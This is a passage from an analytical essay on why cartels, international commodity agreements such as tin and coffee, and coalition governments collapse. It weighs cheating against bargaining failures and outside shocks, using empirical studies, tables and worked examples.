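The prediction about patience has more support. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied price-fixing cases that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, which makes future profits worth less today. Their earlier study of international cartels found no effect of market interest rates, but the risk of breaking up without outside intervention was more than three times as high when a member earned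 too little to cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect future profits because it may not survive to collect them. In Fearon's model, patience also makes parties bargain harder, but these cartels had already agreed on their initial terms.

### Price wars that keep a cartel alive

Green and Porter (1984) showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* that a price war can be part of how a cartel survives, even though it looks like the cartel's end.

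In their model, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces earns more at first but makes a costly price war more likely, and the cartel can set the trigger so that the risk outweighs the gain.

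No firm cheats in this model, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms know this but still cut prices, because if they overlooked low prices, each could overproduce and blame demand. Green and Porter therefore rejected the common view that repeated price wars are a sign of repeated failures to form a cartel.

Their point affects how researchers count failures. Aluminium, copper, sugar and steel producers formed cartels, stopped cooperating and formed them again, some of them six or seven times. One researcher may record several failures where another records one cartel with several periods of punishment. A commitment problem can also do a coalition serious harm without ending it. If the firms in the model could sign a binding contract at no cost, they would avoid every price war, but a count of failures would not show that benefit.

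Real cartels seem to avoid punishing cheating with a price war when they can. In the American sugar industry, members who found violations ignored or matched them. Bromine producers negotiated a payment from the offender. Levenstein and Suslow conclude from such cases that the threat of a price war may help a cartel, but an actual price war is rarely a sign of success.

### How long cartels last

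Cheating does not inevitably doom cartels, since many last for years. Average durations in the samples that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed range from 3.7 to 10 years, though many cartels collapse within a year and others last for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. For comparison, about 62 percent of firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982 had left within five years.

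Later samples give similar figures. The average duration was 8.1 years for 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, and 6.15 years for the 490 American cartels with available dates in the 2015 study. These averages are probably too high for cartels in general, because prosecutors and historians may never notice an attempt that fails within a few months.

### What the breakdown tables show

The 2006 survey brings together four samples in which researchers recorded why international cartels ended. Eckbo's two samples cover 1819 to 1964, Griffin's covers 1888 to 1984, and Suslow's covers 1920 to 1939.

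| Cause of breakdown | Eckbo, sample 1 (23 episodes) | Eckbo, sample 2 (29) | Griffin (54) | Suslow (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and disagreement | 43.5% | 58.6% | 33.3% | 23.9% |
| New competitors or substitutes | 26.1% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| External shock, such as war | 30.4% | – | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Technological change | – | – | 9.3% | – |
| Antitrust indictment | – | – | – | 18.3% |

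Griffin's column adds up to more than 100 percent because he assigned more than one cause to some cartels. His category of external shocks also includes antitrust action and some reorganisations of cartels.

Much of the variation in the first row comes from outside events, especially the Second World War, which ended many of Suslow's cartels. Excluding breakdowns caused by shocks and indictments, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for about 60 percent of breakdowns in each sample (10 of 16 in Eckbo's first, 17 of 29 in his second and 17 of 28 in Suslow's).

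The category "cheating and disagreement" combines the two causes that matter most here, commitment problems and conflicting interests. A firm that secretly sells above its quota has broken terms that it may still prefer to no cartel, while a firm that openly demands a bigger quota wants different terms. Both can lead to a price war, so we can't infer from the 60 percent figure how many cartels failed for lack of enforcement.

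Case histories can separate the two, because a historian with a firm's letters and minutes can see what the members were fighting about. Levenstein and Suslow collected studies of 19 industries with 50 cartel episodes among them. New competitors ended just over a third of the episodes, and bargaining problems ended about a quarter. War ended 15 percent and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended three, or 6 percent. (Some of the studies gave no cause, in a few cases because the cartel still existed.)

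By these figures, bargaining ended about four cartels for every one that cheating ended. If the same ratio held in the four larger samples, cheating would account for about 5 to 11 percent of their breakdowns. This is a rough guess, because Levenstein and Suslow chose their case studies for the quality of the research, and historians tend to write about industries with long or eventful cartel histories.

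### Sorting the causes into the two counts

The three episodes that ended in cheating belong in the narrow count. The failures from new competition belong in neither count, since they came from outside the cartels. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the nineteenth century, and each attempt collapsed within a year or two because new firms could enter the business too easily. Cartels contribute to this problem, since high prices attract new firms.

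The bargaining failures are harder to classify. A contract cannot help firms that never agree on a split, but these firms had agreed on one, and Levenstein and Suslow trace many of their later quarrels to changes in the market. For example, two firms might have equal quotas until one builds a cheaper plant and demands 60 percent. A contract that fixed the quotas permanently would have held that firm to 50 percent. If both firms would have signed such a contract at the start, the failure belongs in the broad count.

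Counting every bargaining failure this way would raise the broad count to about 31 percent of the 50 episodes. The true share is probably lower, because firms often do not want to be bound for so long. A British government study found that cartel agreements before the Second World War most often ran for three to five years, and that members rarely renewed them without substantial changes.

Some commitment failures may also be counted under other causes. Before the First World War, the American firm Dow Chemical and a group of German bromine producers had agreed to stay out of each other's markets. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow by selling in its markets, and Dow moved into theirs. The war ended the agreement by making it unenforceable, though a table of causes would list only the war. A binding contract might have held Dow to the agreement.

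### Confession as a way of leaving

Prosecutors have ended most of the cartels in recent samples. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990, and recorded the main factor in each one's final breakup.

| Main cause of breakup | Cartels | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action without a voluntary amnesty application | 49 | 7.8 years |
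| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 years |
| Growing competition from outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 years |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 years |

Antitrust action ended 66 of the 81 cartels, or about four in five. The share is high partly because the sample contains only cartels that were caught.

In 17 of these cases, however, a member had brought the authorities in. Since 1993, the United States has offered automatic amnesty from criminal penalties to the first member that comes forward before an investigation begins, and the European Commission has a similar policy. A firm that has decided to leave a cartel and compete has a strong incentive to apply at the same time, because it is already giving up the cartel's profits and amnesty protects it from prosecution. The cartel's end is then recorded as an antitrust case, even though the cause was a member's defection.

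Firms seem to weigh what a cartel is worth before they confess. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, gave evidence about another in methionine, a feed additive. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large competitor had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc said nothing about a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow class confessions made under this sort of pressure with the 49, so that group may contain some defections too.

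Firms that apply for amnesty leave their cartels for different reasons, and the application alone does not show which. Shell reported the European wax cartel in March 2005, a month after a meeting at which the members had failed to agree on prices, which suggests a bargaining problem. A member of a cartel in laminated tubes confessed because it wanted to sell in the United States, which the agreement did not allow. Other firms may confess out of fear. Only the first applicant is sure of full amnesty, so a firm that expects a partner to confess may hurry to do so first, even if every member would rather stay silent. The same race to leave first breaks up wartime coalitions after a defeat, and such cases belong in the narrow count.

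If we count only the six cartels whose end the study attributes to cheating, the share is 7 percent, close to the 6 percent in the case histories. Adding all 17 amnesty cases raises it to 28 percent. The narrow count for this sample probably lies between 7 and 28 percent, though undetected defections among the 49 could push it higher.

It is unclear how much amnesty policies have destabilised cartels. In the 2010 study, the risk of breakup was about four times as high after 1995, when enforcement against international cartels became much more aggressive. The 2015 study found that the stronger American amnesty policy had no significant effect on breakups, though fewer cartels may have formed. The 2015 study has no information on why each cartel ended.

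### Does monitoring hide the problem?

One objection is that cheating may rarely end cartels only because they work so hard to prevent it. If so, cheating could still be a serious threat despite these low figures.

Cartels put a lot of effort into preventing cheating. About 80 percent of those in the 2010 study exchanged figures on sales, output or prices. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives known as "the masters" set the broad terms, while lower-level managers called "the sherpas" compared sales every month. Some European cartels sent their figures to a Swiss company, Fides, which collected them and sent back totals. Many older cartels sold everything through a joint agency, so no member could offer secret discounts.

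A third of the cartels in the 2010 study also had a compensation scheme. Typically, a firm that had sold more than its share by the end of the year had to buy the excess amount from firms that had sold less than theirs. Cartels with such a scheme were 86 percent less likely to break up in any given year, not counting breakups caused by antitrust action that no member had invited. Cartels that had retaliated against a member were about four times as likely to break up. Both results are based on only 32 breakups.

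Neither result proves cause and effect. Firms that trust each other may find it easier to set up a compensation scheme, and retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel in trouble. Some retaliation also arose from disputes over the terms of the agreement rather than from cheating. For example, when the Danish pipe maker Løgstør refused the terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20 percent.

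Monitoring on its own had no significant effect in the 2010 study. It may do little, or the cartels most at risk from cheating may monitor the most. Zhou (2012) tried to separate these explanations in a preliminary discussion paper, *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, using data on 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered. About 41 percent combined monitoring with compensation. In a simple comparison, these cartels lasted no longer than the rest.

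Zhou then used the number of national languages among the members to correct for cartels choosing whether to set up monitoring with compensation. The managers who exchange monthly figures may not speak foreign languages, so a cartel with many languages is less likely to set up such a system, whether or not it needs one. After this correction, the system reduced the likelihood of breakup by a factor of more than seven. The method works only if language has no other effect on how long a cartel lasts. Zhou tried to rule out other channels, such as distance and cultural differences, but firms that share a language may also find it easier to trust each other and settle disputes.

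The objection is therefore at least partly right. The breakdown tables show how many cartels ended because of cheating despite their members' precautions, and many more might have failed without those precautions. But compensation schemes also have a benefit unrelated to cheating, because they settle in advance what happens when demand shifts and one firm sells less than planned, which would otherwise be a reason to renegotiate.

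The tables also omit many attempts that failed before a cartel had learned to police itself. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade, mostly without success, before they formed a working cartel in 1894. A historian of the industry blames one of the earlier failures partly on the lack of any means of control. The 1894 cartel had better controls, and its successor of 1906 lasted 50 years. The 50 episodes in the case studies include both cartels but none of the brewers' earlier attempts.

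## Did legal backing save cartels and commodity agreements?

If precautions against cheating keep many cartels from collapsing, cartels that can take their members to court should last even longer. Some countries have allowed cartels to do this, and governments have signed treaties to restrict trade in coffee, tin and other commodities. None of these arrangements bound members as tightly as the contracts in the binding-contract test would, but they are the closest historical examples.

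### Lawful but not enforceable

A cartel can be legal even if no court will enforce its agreement. Germany's highest court ruled in 1897 that cartel contracts were binding, so a German cartel could sue a member that broke one. Legal cartels often could not do this. Suslow (2005), in *Cartel contract duration*, notes that European law tolerated cartels between the world wars, but members still had to enforce their contracts themselves.

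Finland was similar. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) studied 898 cartels from a Finnish government register that covers 1959 to 1990. Long-serving officials could remember only one lawsuit over a cartel contract, in the early 1980s. The court awarded damages, and the case led to a 1988 law that voided penalties in cartel contracts. A firm that sued its partners therefore risked weakening the legal position of every cartel in the country. Some contracts sent disputes to private arbitration instead, but the arbitration was secret, so nobody knows how often members used it.

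Legality still helped these cartels, because members could meet openly and write down exactly what they agreed. In a closer study of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels, Hyytinen and colleagues found that cartels with quotas were more likely to have written rules on monitoring, fines and disputes than cartels that only fixed prices.

American exporters had a similar freedom under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, the subject of Whitney's *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (1993). The Act let firms form associations to sell abroad as long as they did not manipulate prices at home. Dick, in *When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?* (1996), found that these associations lasted longer when they covered most of their industry, had side agreements with foreign competitors, and operated while prices were stable and demand was growing. The first two conditions mainly protect a cartel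 from outsiders, which a contract among its members cannot do.

### Contracts that Austrian courts would enforce

Austria went further by making registered cartel contracts binding. From 1951 until it joined the European Union in 1995, most cartels were legal if they registered, and members could enforce their contract through the fines and arbitration it provided for, or by going to court. Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues (2015), in *Registered Cartels in Austria*, read 80 contracts between competitors that were on the register in 1973 or later.

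| Provision | Contracts out of 80 |
|---|---|
| An arbitration panel | 64 |
| Reports to the cartel on request | 61 |
| Fines for breaking the contract | 51 |
| Regular reports | 46 |
| Compensation between members that missed their quotas | 34 |
| Expulsion | 30 |
| A deposit to guarantee payment of fines | 16 |

Nine of the 16 deposits were unlimited. Members usually handed over a signed promise to pay with the amount left blank. But most fines were small. In the 36 contracts that stated a maximum fine, the median maximum was about €5,100 in 2014 money, and Fink and colleagues infer that fines were not critical to enforcement. The possibility of a lawsuit may have mattered more.

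The contracts stayed on the register for an average of 14.3 years, compared with 8.1 years for the international cartels convicted since 1990. The two samples are hard to compare, so this gap is weaker evidence for enforcement than it looks. Of the 80 Austrian cartels, 52 already existed when the measurement period began in 1976, and a sample of existing cartels contains too many long-lived ones. Suppose that every year two cartels form, one that will last a year and one that will last 20. Their average life is 10.5 years. But on any given day, one short-lived cartel and 20 long-lived ones exist, and those 21 last about 19 years on average.

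Other features of the data push the average down. Each cartel's duration is counted only from 1976, even if it formed earlier, and only until 2006, when the register closed. Austrian firms could also coordinate through a joint body of employers, unions and farmers, which reviewed requests for price increases, often from whole industries. Most registered cartels took part, so their longevity may owe as much to official price-setting as to the courts.

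Austrian law also let a cartel member leave with no more than six months' notice and barred the cartel from penalising it for going. In 21 of the contracts, one member's exit allowed all the others to leave immediately. The courts could punish a firm for cheating while it was a member, but they could not make it stay. The law therefore provided a remedy for the failures in the narrow count but almost none for the additional failures in the broad count.

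Cartels that used only quotas lasted an average of 9.2 years, the shortest of any type, although all ten required regular reports and nine had a compensation scheme. Fink and colleagues suggest that the official reviewers distrusted quotas and insisted on shorter contracts. Quotas also need renegotiating when some firms grow faster than others, and a court cannot do that for the members. Some contracts let the members' meeting set output, and among those that stated the required majority, the average was 87 percent. Members had to reach that majority themselves before a court had a decision to enforce.

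### How commodity agreements worked

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between exporting and importing countries to regulate trade in a product. In a chapter of Prakash's *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets* (2011), the economist Christopher Gilbert lists six products whose agreements included powers to intervene in the market: cocoa, coffee, natural rubber, sugar, tin and wheat. Most of these agreements relied on export quotas, a buffer stock, or both.

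An export quota limits how much each country may sell abroad. Governments preferred to control exports because they could not easily control the output of thousands of small farmers. When farmers grew more than the quota, the exporting country had to store the surplus at its own expense. Quotas can raise a very low price, but they cannot make anyone produce more when the price is too high.

A buffer stock is a store of the commodity with a manager who buys when the price falls to an agreed floor and sells when it rises to an agreed ceiling. This works if gluts and shortages alternate. But if producers supply 105 units a year at the floor price and customers want only 100, the manager has to buy 5 units every year until the money runs out. Private firms also have less reason to keep their own stocks when the manager promises to buy at the floor, so the manager may end up holding the entire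 surplus. The ceiling fails if traders suspect that the stock is too small to hold the price down, because they will hurry to buy all of it.

These treaties had weaker enforcement than the Austrian contracts, because a government that exported too much did not have to answer to a domestic court. According to Gilbert, exporters avoided overselling for the same reason members of a private cartel do: they knew an obvious violation would encourage others. The agreements also had no way to share profits among members, so low-cost producers, who had the most to gain from expanding, were often the least committed.

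Even so, cheating is rarely the recorded cause of failure. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025) reviews more than 20 agreements and cartels from before the Second World War. The clearest failure of enforcement is the 1933 wheat pact between nine exporters and 12 importers, which collapsed within a year because of weak monitoring and a bumper harvest. Production by outsiders is a much more common cause. Brazil grew over 85 percent of the world's coffee when it began restricting supply in 1905. The higher prices encouraged other countries to plant coffee, and by 1940 Brazil's share had fallen to 55 percent.

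A few early agreements succeeded because they had narrower aims. A copper cartel founded in 1918 and a tin pool founded in 1921 sold off surpluses left by the First World War. Both dissolved in 1924, once the surpluses were sold.

### How the post-war agreements ended

All six main agreements after the Second World War eventually collapsed. The table lists the causes that the World Bank and Gilbert give, along with a judgement about whether a contract binding only the members would have helped.

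| Agreement | Main tools | Recorded causes of the collapse | Would a binding contract have held it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin, 1956–85 | Export quotas, buffer stock | New producers, substitutes, exhausted funds | Probably not |
| Coffee, 1962–89 | Export quotas | New producers | Possibly |
| Cocoa, 1972–93 | Buffer stock, export quotas | Exhausted funds, poor compliance, missing members | Possibly |
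| Sugar, 1953–84 | Export quotas | Exports from non-members | No |
| Natural rubber, 1979–99 | Buffer stock | Currency crisis, members' withdrawal | Possibly, but on bad terms |
| Wheat, 1949–71 | Price commitments | Failure to stabilise prices, start of a price boom | Possibly |

By these dates, the agreements lasted an average of 25 years, much longer than most cartels. But how long an agreement formally lasted is a poor measure of its success. During the agreements, prices were less volatile for tin and wheat, more volatile for sugar, and about the same for the rest.

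The sugar agreement is the simplest case. The European Community never joined it, and by 1978 the Community had become the world's largest net exporter of sugar. Even if the members had kept every promise to each other, that would not have limited how much the Community sold.

In cocoa, several problems overlapped. The World Bank points out that the largest producer, Côte d'Ivoire, and the largest consumer, the United States, were not members, but this explains the early years better than the end. By 1987, members accounted for 90 percent of world exports, according to SUNS (1987), a bulletin on trade and development. They could not have reached that share without Côte d'Ivoire. An official of the cocoa organisation estimated that purchases costing about $170 million had benefited producers by $1.0–1.2 billion over the three seasons from 1981/82. If that is even roughly right, exporters had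 good reason to keep the agreement. But the estimate came from the organisation itself, which still failed to keep prices within the agreed range.

The rubber agreement shows how enforcement can make things worse. It set its prices using an index of members' currencies. When those currencies crashed in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the price of rubber rose in local money, which triggered sales from the buffer stock even though demand was weak. Major producers then withdrew. A binding contract might have kept them in, but it would have required them to keep selling into a falling market.

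Under the wheat agreement, exporters promised to sell at no more than a maximum price and importers promised to pay at least a minimum. Exporters had a reason to break their promise when prices boomed, and importers when prices slumped. A contract could have held both sides to their promises, as in any insurance scheme. But the members grew only about 20 percent of the world's wheat, so they could not have controlled the world price even if they had all complied.

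### Tin: the fund that ran out of money

The International Tin Council, which ran the tin agreements, began work in 1956. It could limit members' exports and had a buffer stock to keep the price between a floor and a ceiling. This was fairly easy at first because, according to the Multinational Monitor, four members produced 80 percent of the world's tin.

Tin cost about $3,700 a tonne in 1972, according to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*, and peaked at nearly $16,800 in 1980, according to MetalCharts' *Tin Price in 1985*. Inflation explains part of the rise. The high price gave manufacturers a reason to switch to aluminium and made it profitable to open new mines, particularly in Brazil, which had not joined the agreement. By 1984 the average price had fallen to $12,233.

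Output from non-members can leave members worse off than if they had no agreement, even when no member cheats. Suppose, as an invented example, that the members' tin costs 6 a unit to produce and sells for 12 under an agreement. Without the agreement, they would sell 150 units at 9 each and make a profit of 450. At a price of 12, customers want 160 units. If outsiders supply 20 of these, the members can sell 140 and make a profit of 840. If outsiders expand to 90, the members can sell only 70 and their profit falls to 420, which is less than they would make without the agreement.

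A buffer stock can postpone this result by buying the tin that members cannot sell. When the sixth tin agreement began in 1982, it took over 27,666 of the 49,385 tonnes in the stock, SUNS reported. By October 1985 the council had a surplus of about 64,000 tonnes and debts of $1.2 billion. At that year's average price of $11,539 a tonne, the surplus was worth only about $740 million, and selling it quickly would have driven the price down further.

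On 24 October 1985 the council announced that it could not pay the banks and metal brokers it owed. The price of tin collapsed, and mines closed. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) puts the default at almost £900 million and concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control of a large share of production.

The result of the binding-contract test depends on what the contract covers. A contract to obey the export quotas would have changed little, because the serious problem in Gilbert's account was Brazil's expansion, not cheating by members. But a contract to cover all the council's losses would have let it keep buying for longer. Some officials at the United Nations trade body argued in 1987 that the collapse could never have happened if the council had been linked to a planned international fund for commodities. More money would have helped if the glut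 was temporary. If the glut was lasting, buying at the floor price also supported the new mines that were causing it, and governments would have had good reason to refuse an unlimited commitment.

Later events suggest that the glut was not temporary. Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* describes a second attempt by tin-producing countries to restrict supply. Sales from Brazil and China did much to defeat it. A contract that included Brazil might have worked, but Brazil, as a low-cost producer, would have wanted a large quota or a payment to join. Brazil's absence was a failure to form a larger coalition, and neither count includes it.

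Tin's collapse does not prove that controls must fail. Metal News' *Economic History* (2010) reports that the historian John Hillman warned against dismissing the whole experience of commodity control because of the collapse, since the free market that followed also produced extreme prices.

### Coffee: a quarrel over shares

The 1962 coffee agreement joined 42 producers with seven major consumers. It needed the support of the United States, the largest buyer, which would have to pay more for its coffee. Gilbert notes that the United States agreed shortly after the Cuban revolution, and that many people think it accepted higher prices to help friendly governments in Latin America.

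Quotas based on past exports suited established producers better than growing ones. The immediate cause of the coffee agreement's collapse was a dispute among its members, who could not agree on new quotas in 1989 and suspended the existing ones that July. The Weltagrarbericht's *Influence of Trade Regimes and Agreements on AKST* attributes much of the collapse to the spread of coffee-growing outside the countries with quotas, and the World Bank names Vietnam, but most of Vietnam's expansion came in the 1990s, after the agreement failed.

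Exporting countries then sold the coffee they had been storing, and prices stayed low for the next five years. Most exporters were probably worse off, so Deadlock among them is unlikely. They still wanted higher prices but disagreed about how to divide the market, so this part of the failure was a bargaining problem.

A contract signed in 1962 could have fixed the shares permanently and prevented the quarrel. But few governments would have signed it, because countries that expected to grow would have had to give up that growth for decades, and the United States would have had to keep paying for a policy it adopted for Cold War reasons. Members' goals had also changed. By the 1990s, according to *International Commodity Control*, governments in the main producing countries had turned from central marketing boards and quotas towards efficiency and competition. The coffee case therefore belongs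 at most in the broad count.

Poor compliance is a recorded cause of failure for only one of the six post-war agreements, cocoa, so the narrow count is at most one. The broad count is at most four, and it reaches four only if the members of the coffee, cocoa, rubber and wheat agreements would all have accepted permanent commitments, which is doubtful. Both counts depend on brief histories of a few cases, and smuggling or quiet overselling may have done more damage than those histories record. But better enforcement among members would not have kept Brazilian tin or European sugar off the market.

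## Why do coalition governments end early?

Parties that govern together are in much the same position as the coffee exporters: they sign an agreement that no court will enforce, and circumstances may change before it expires. But there is better evidence about coalition governments. The partners and the date the government fell are public, and researchers can measure how far apart the parties are on policy. The coalition also has a natural deadline, the next regular election, because the partners normally mean to govern until then.

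### What the records show

Bergman, Ilonszki and Hellström had country experts classify how cabinets in ten Central and Eastern European countries ended between 2008 and 2021. Of 87 endings, 53 (61 percent) were discretionary, meaning that politicians ended the cabinet before the regular election.

| Recorded reason | Cabinets | Share of the 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular election | 30 | 34% |
| Policy conflict between partners | 16 | 18% |
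| Defeat by the opposition in parliament | 12 | 14% |
| Early election | 8 | 9% |
| Conflict over personnel | 7 | 8% |
| Conflict within one of the parties | 5 | 6% |
| Voluntary enlargement of the coalition | 1 | 1% |

The rows do not add up to 87 because some endings have several recorded reasons and others have none. Bergman and colleagues report a similar pattern in Western Europe, except that about a quarter of cabinets there end in an early election. In Central and Eastern Europe, parties more often resign and look for new partners in the same parliament. The experts found no case there of a government calling an early election just because it was doing well in the polls.

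The share of coalitions that end early depends on what counts as a new government, a problem Damgaard (1994) raised in *Termination of Danish Government Coalitions*. Bergman and colleagues count a new cabinet whenever the prime minister changes, even if the same parties stay in office, so some of the 53 were not failed coalitions.

The table has no row for outside events, although many governments in the region collapsed after the financial crisis of 2008, some after a delay. In *Toward a theoretical explanation of premature cabinet termination*, Grofman and Van Roozendaal (1994) argue that a shock brings down a cabinet only when politicians expect to gain votes, policies or ministerial posts by ending it.

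### When an election is worth more than the coalition

Lupia and Strøm (1995) turned this idea into a bargaining model in *Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections*. In the model, each party compares what it gets from the coalition with what it could get from an election or new partners, and an event matters if it changes that comparison.

Suppose parties A and B govern together, and either can force an election by leaving. Holding office for the rest of the term is worth 100, of which A gets 60 and B gets 40. A expects an election to be worth 45 after campaign costs, and B expects it to be worth 30, so both stay.

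B then rises in the polls at A's expense. An election is now worth 50 to B and 35 to A, so B would rather leave than keep its 40. But the coalition is still worth 100 to the two parties together, and an election only 85, so A can offer B more. If A takes 45 and B takes 55, both do better than in an election. Real coalitions can make such adjustments. *The Impact of Cabinet Reshuffles* (Giannetti et al., 2023) notes that parties sometimes increase their share of cabinet posts after a government has taken office, and that governments create, split and merge ministries.

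Now suppose a scandal ruins the opposition instead, and an election becomes worth 55 to A and 50 to B. They need at least 105 between them to stay, but the coalition is worth only 100. No split satisfies both, so the government falls. Lupia and Strøm conclude that shocks do not automatically end coalitions, and that parties with good electoral prospects do not always force an election.

The model also predicts that the risk of an early election rises as the regular one approaches, because a party that forces an election late in the term gives up less time in office. Data from 15 countries give the model qualified support.

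Nobody in this example has broken a promise or doubts anyone else's word. Distrust can end the same coalition without any change in the polls. Suppose A wants a tax cut this year and B wants higher pensions next year. Each law is worth 30 to the party that wants it and leaves the other party 10 worse off, so both gain 20 if both laws pass. But once A has its tax cut, it can avoid the loss of 10 by voting against the pensions. B will therefore vote for the tax cut only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that A will vote for the pensions. Otherwise the deal fails, although both parties want it. A binding contract would save this deal, so the failure belongs in the narrow count.

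After the scandal, by contrast, any contract that kept B in office would leave the two parties 5 worse off in total than an election would. If they had foreseen such an event when they formed the government, they would have had good reason to include an exit clause.

### Would the parties want to be bound?

In 1989 the Norwegian Conservatives, Christian Democrats and Centre Party formed a government under Jan Syse, with an exit written into their coalition agreement. *Serious Conflicts with Benign Outcomes* (So 2023) describes this "suicide paragraph", under which the coalition would dissolve if an issue the parties had left unresolved became politically important. That issue was European integration, which the Conservatives favoured and the Centre Party strongly opposed. Negotiations on the European Economic Area began in 1990, the two parties could not agree on how to carry out its terms,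 and the Centre Party withdrew. A court that enforced the coalition agreement to the letter would therefore have ended the coalition.

The Centre Party's vote rose by about 10 percentage points at the next election. To look for a wider pattern, So examined the election results of 591 governing parties in 15 Western European countries between 1950 and 2019. Many more governments broke up over policy than over scandals, personal quarrels and other non-policy conflicts. Junior partners involved in a break-up over policy did about 3.6 points better at the next election than they otherwise would have, while the prime minister's party neither gained nor lost. After a non-policy break-up, the prime minister's party lost about 5.8 points if it shared responsibility, although So warns that this estimate rests on few cases.

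So's explanation is that voters dislike compromise and reward a small party that gives up office for its principles. Parties may instead leave when they already expect to gain votes, as the Lupia and Strøm model predicts. Either way, voters do not seem to punish junior partners for walking out over policy, so elections are a poor way to enforce coalition agreements. This also gives small parties a reason to describe any quarrel as a policy dispute, so some break-ups that began with distrust may be misclassified as policy conflicts.

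The opposite error is also possible. The Irish government fell in 1994 over what So classes as a non-policy conflict. The prime minister, Albert Reynolds, wanted to make the attorney general president of the High Court, despite a public outcry over the delayed extradition of a priest accused of child abuse. Reynolds made the appointment at a cabinet meeting without the Labour ministers, and Labour left the coalition. This could be called a breach of trust between partners, but Labour also had an alternative coalition available. It soon formed a new government with two other parties, without an election.

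For the ten Central and Eastern European countries, the recorded reasons for early endings give a rough ceiling on the broad count. Conflicts between partners over policy or personnel account for 23 of the 53 early endings (43 percent), and adding all eight early elections raises the share to 58 percent. A contract between the coalition parties would not have stopped the opposition from winning a vote or a party from splitting, though the government may have lost some of those votes because a partner defected.

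The true broad count is probably well below this ceiling, because parties that gain votes by leaving over policy would hesitate to give up the right to do so. The narrow count is smaller still. These records have no category for broken promises, so they can't be used to count how many of the 23 conflicts began with one.

### Does ideological distance predict a break-up?

If conflicting interests end many coalitions, governments whose members disagree more should fall sooner. Early researchers tested whether such disagreement and other fixed features of a government, such as its number of parties, predicted how long it lasted. These features explained no more than about 30 percent of the variation, and many researchers turned to the effects of unpredictable events. Later work combined the two approaches, as Giannetti and colleagues describe.

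Ideology affects how stable a coalition is. Greene (2016), in *Working through the issues*, cites work by Paul Warwick and others which found that "connected" coalitions are more stable. A coalition is connected if it includes every party whose position falls between those of its two most extreme members. Centrist parties also make a cabinet more stable.

Greene argues that connected coalitions last longer because their members have less to gain by switching partners. Suppose three parties sit at positions 3, 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale from left to right. If 3 and 7 govern without 5, each has a closer potential partner outside the government. If 3 and 5 govern together, party 3 has no closer partner to turn to. This explanation fits the Lupia and Strøm model.

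If coalitions whose parties are further apart on policy tend to end earlier, that is evidence for conflicting interests, but distance can also make distrust worse. A minister whose party wanted a very different policy has more reason to depart from the agreed one when nobody is watching. The correlation would therefore appear whether coalitions ended because of conflicting interests or distrust.

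### Written agreements and watchdogs

Parties take several steps to prevent such departures. In Central and Eastern Europe, 77 of the 85 coalition cabinets formed between 2008 and 2021 had a written agreement, and nearly all of these agreements were public. Bergman and colleagues argue that parties are more likely to keep a published agreement because voters can see when they break it. In eight of the ten countries, coalitions commonly settled disputes in a standing committee of party leaders. Many also appointed "watchdog" junior ministers, whom one party places in a partner's ministry to report on what the minister is doing.

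Klüver, Bäck and Krauss (2023) argue in *Coalition Agreements as Control Devices* that coalition agreements keep partners in line even though they are not legally binding. In *Stability Through Control*, Krauss examined whether comprehensive agreements reduce the risk that a government ends early, and found that coalition agreements make cabinets more stable.

As with detailed peace settlements, earlier trust between the parties might explain both a long agreement and the government's survival. Governments formed by parties that had allied before the election end early considerably less often, which is some evidence that prior goodwill matters. But Bergman and colleagues suggest that parties with small differences and high trust may not need a written contract at all, and Klüver and colleagues argue that parties negotiate about an issue only if they disagree on it and it matters to all of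 them. If long agreements reflect disagreement or distrust, the coalitions that write them start out at greater risk of ending early, and simply comparing coalitions with long and short agreements understates how much the agreements help.

However, more disagreement does not always produce a longer coalition agreement. Bowler, Bräuninger and colleagues (*Let's Just Agree to Disagree*, 2016) describe a trade-off between settling policy in advance and setting up procedures for settling disputes later. Bergman and colleagues cite this work as finding that ideologically divided coalitions tend to write shorter agreements and rely more on procedures. The longest agreements may therefore come from parties that disagree about many things but can still compromise, and their coalitions might have lasted without a long agreement.

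Bergman and colleagues' figures allow a crude check across countries:

| Group of countries | Cabinets | Ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Longer agreements than average (Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Slovenia) | 33 | 73% |
| Shorter agreements than average (the other six) | 54 | 54% |
| Watchdogs in most cabinets (Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia) | 43 | 60% |
| Watchdogs in half of cabinets or fewer (the other five) | 44 | 61% |

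Countries with longer agreements had more early endings, which is the opposite of what Krauss found for individual coalitions. Part of the gap comes from Hungary and Poland, where a single party dominated the government. Without them, the rate of early endings in countries with shorter agreements rises to 62 percent. Watchdogs made no visible difference. As with monitoring in cartels, watchdogs may do little, or the coalitions most at risk may use them most.

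Even if agreements do prolong governments, the reason may be partly better bargaining, not only better enforcement. Months of negotiation settle disputes that would otherwise come up later and reveal what each party will accept.

### A Dutch tax deal and a charge of bad faith

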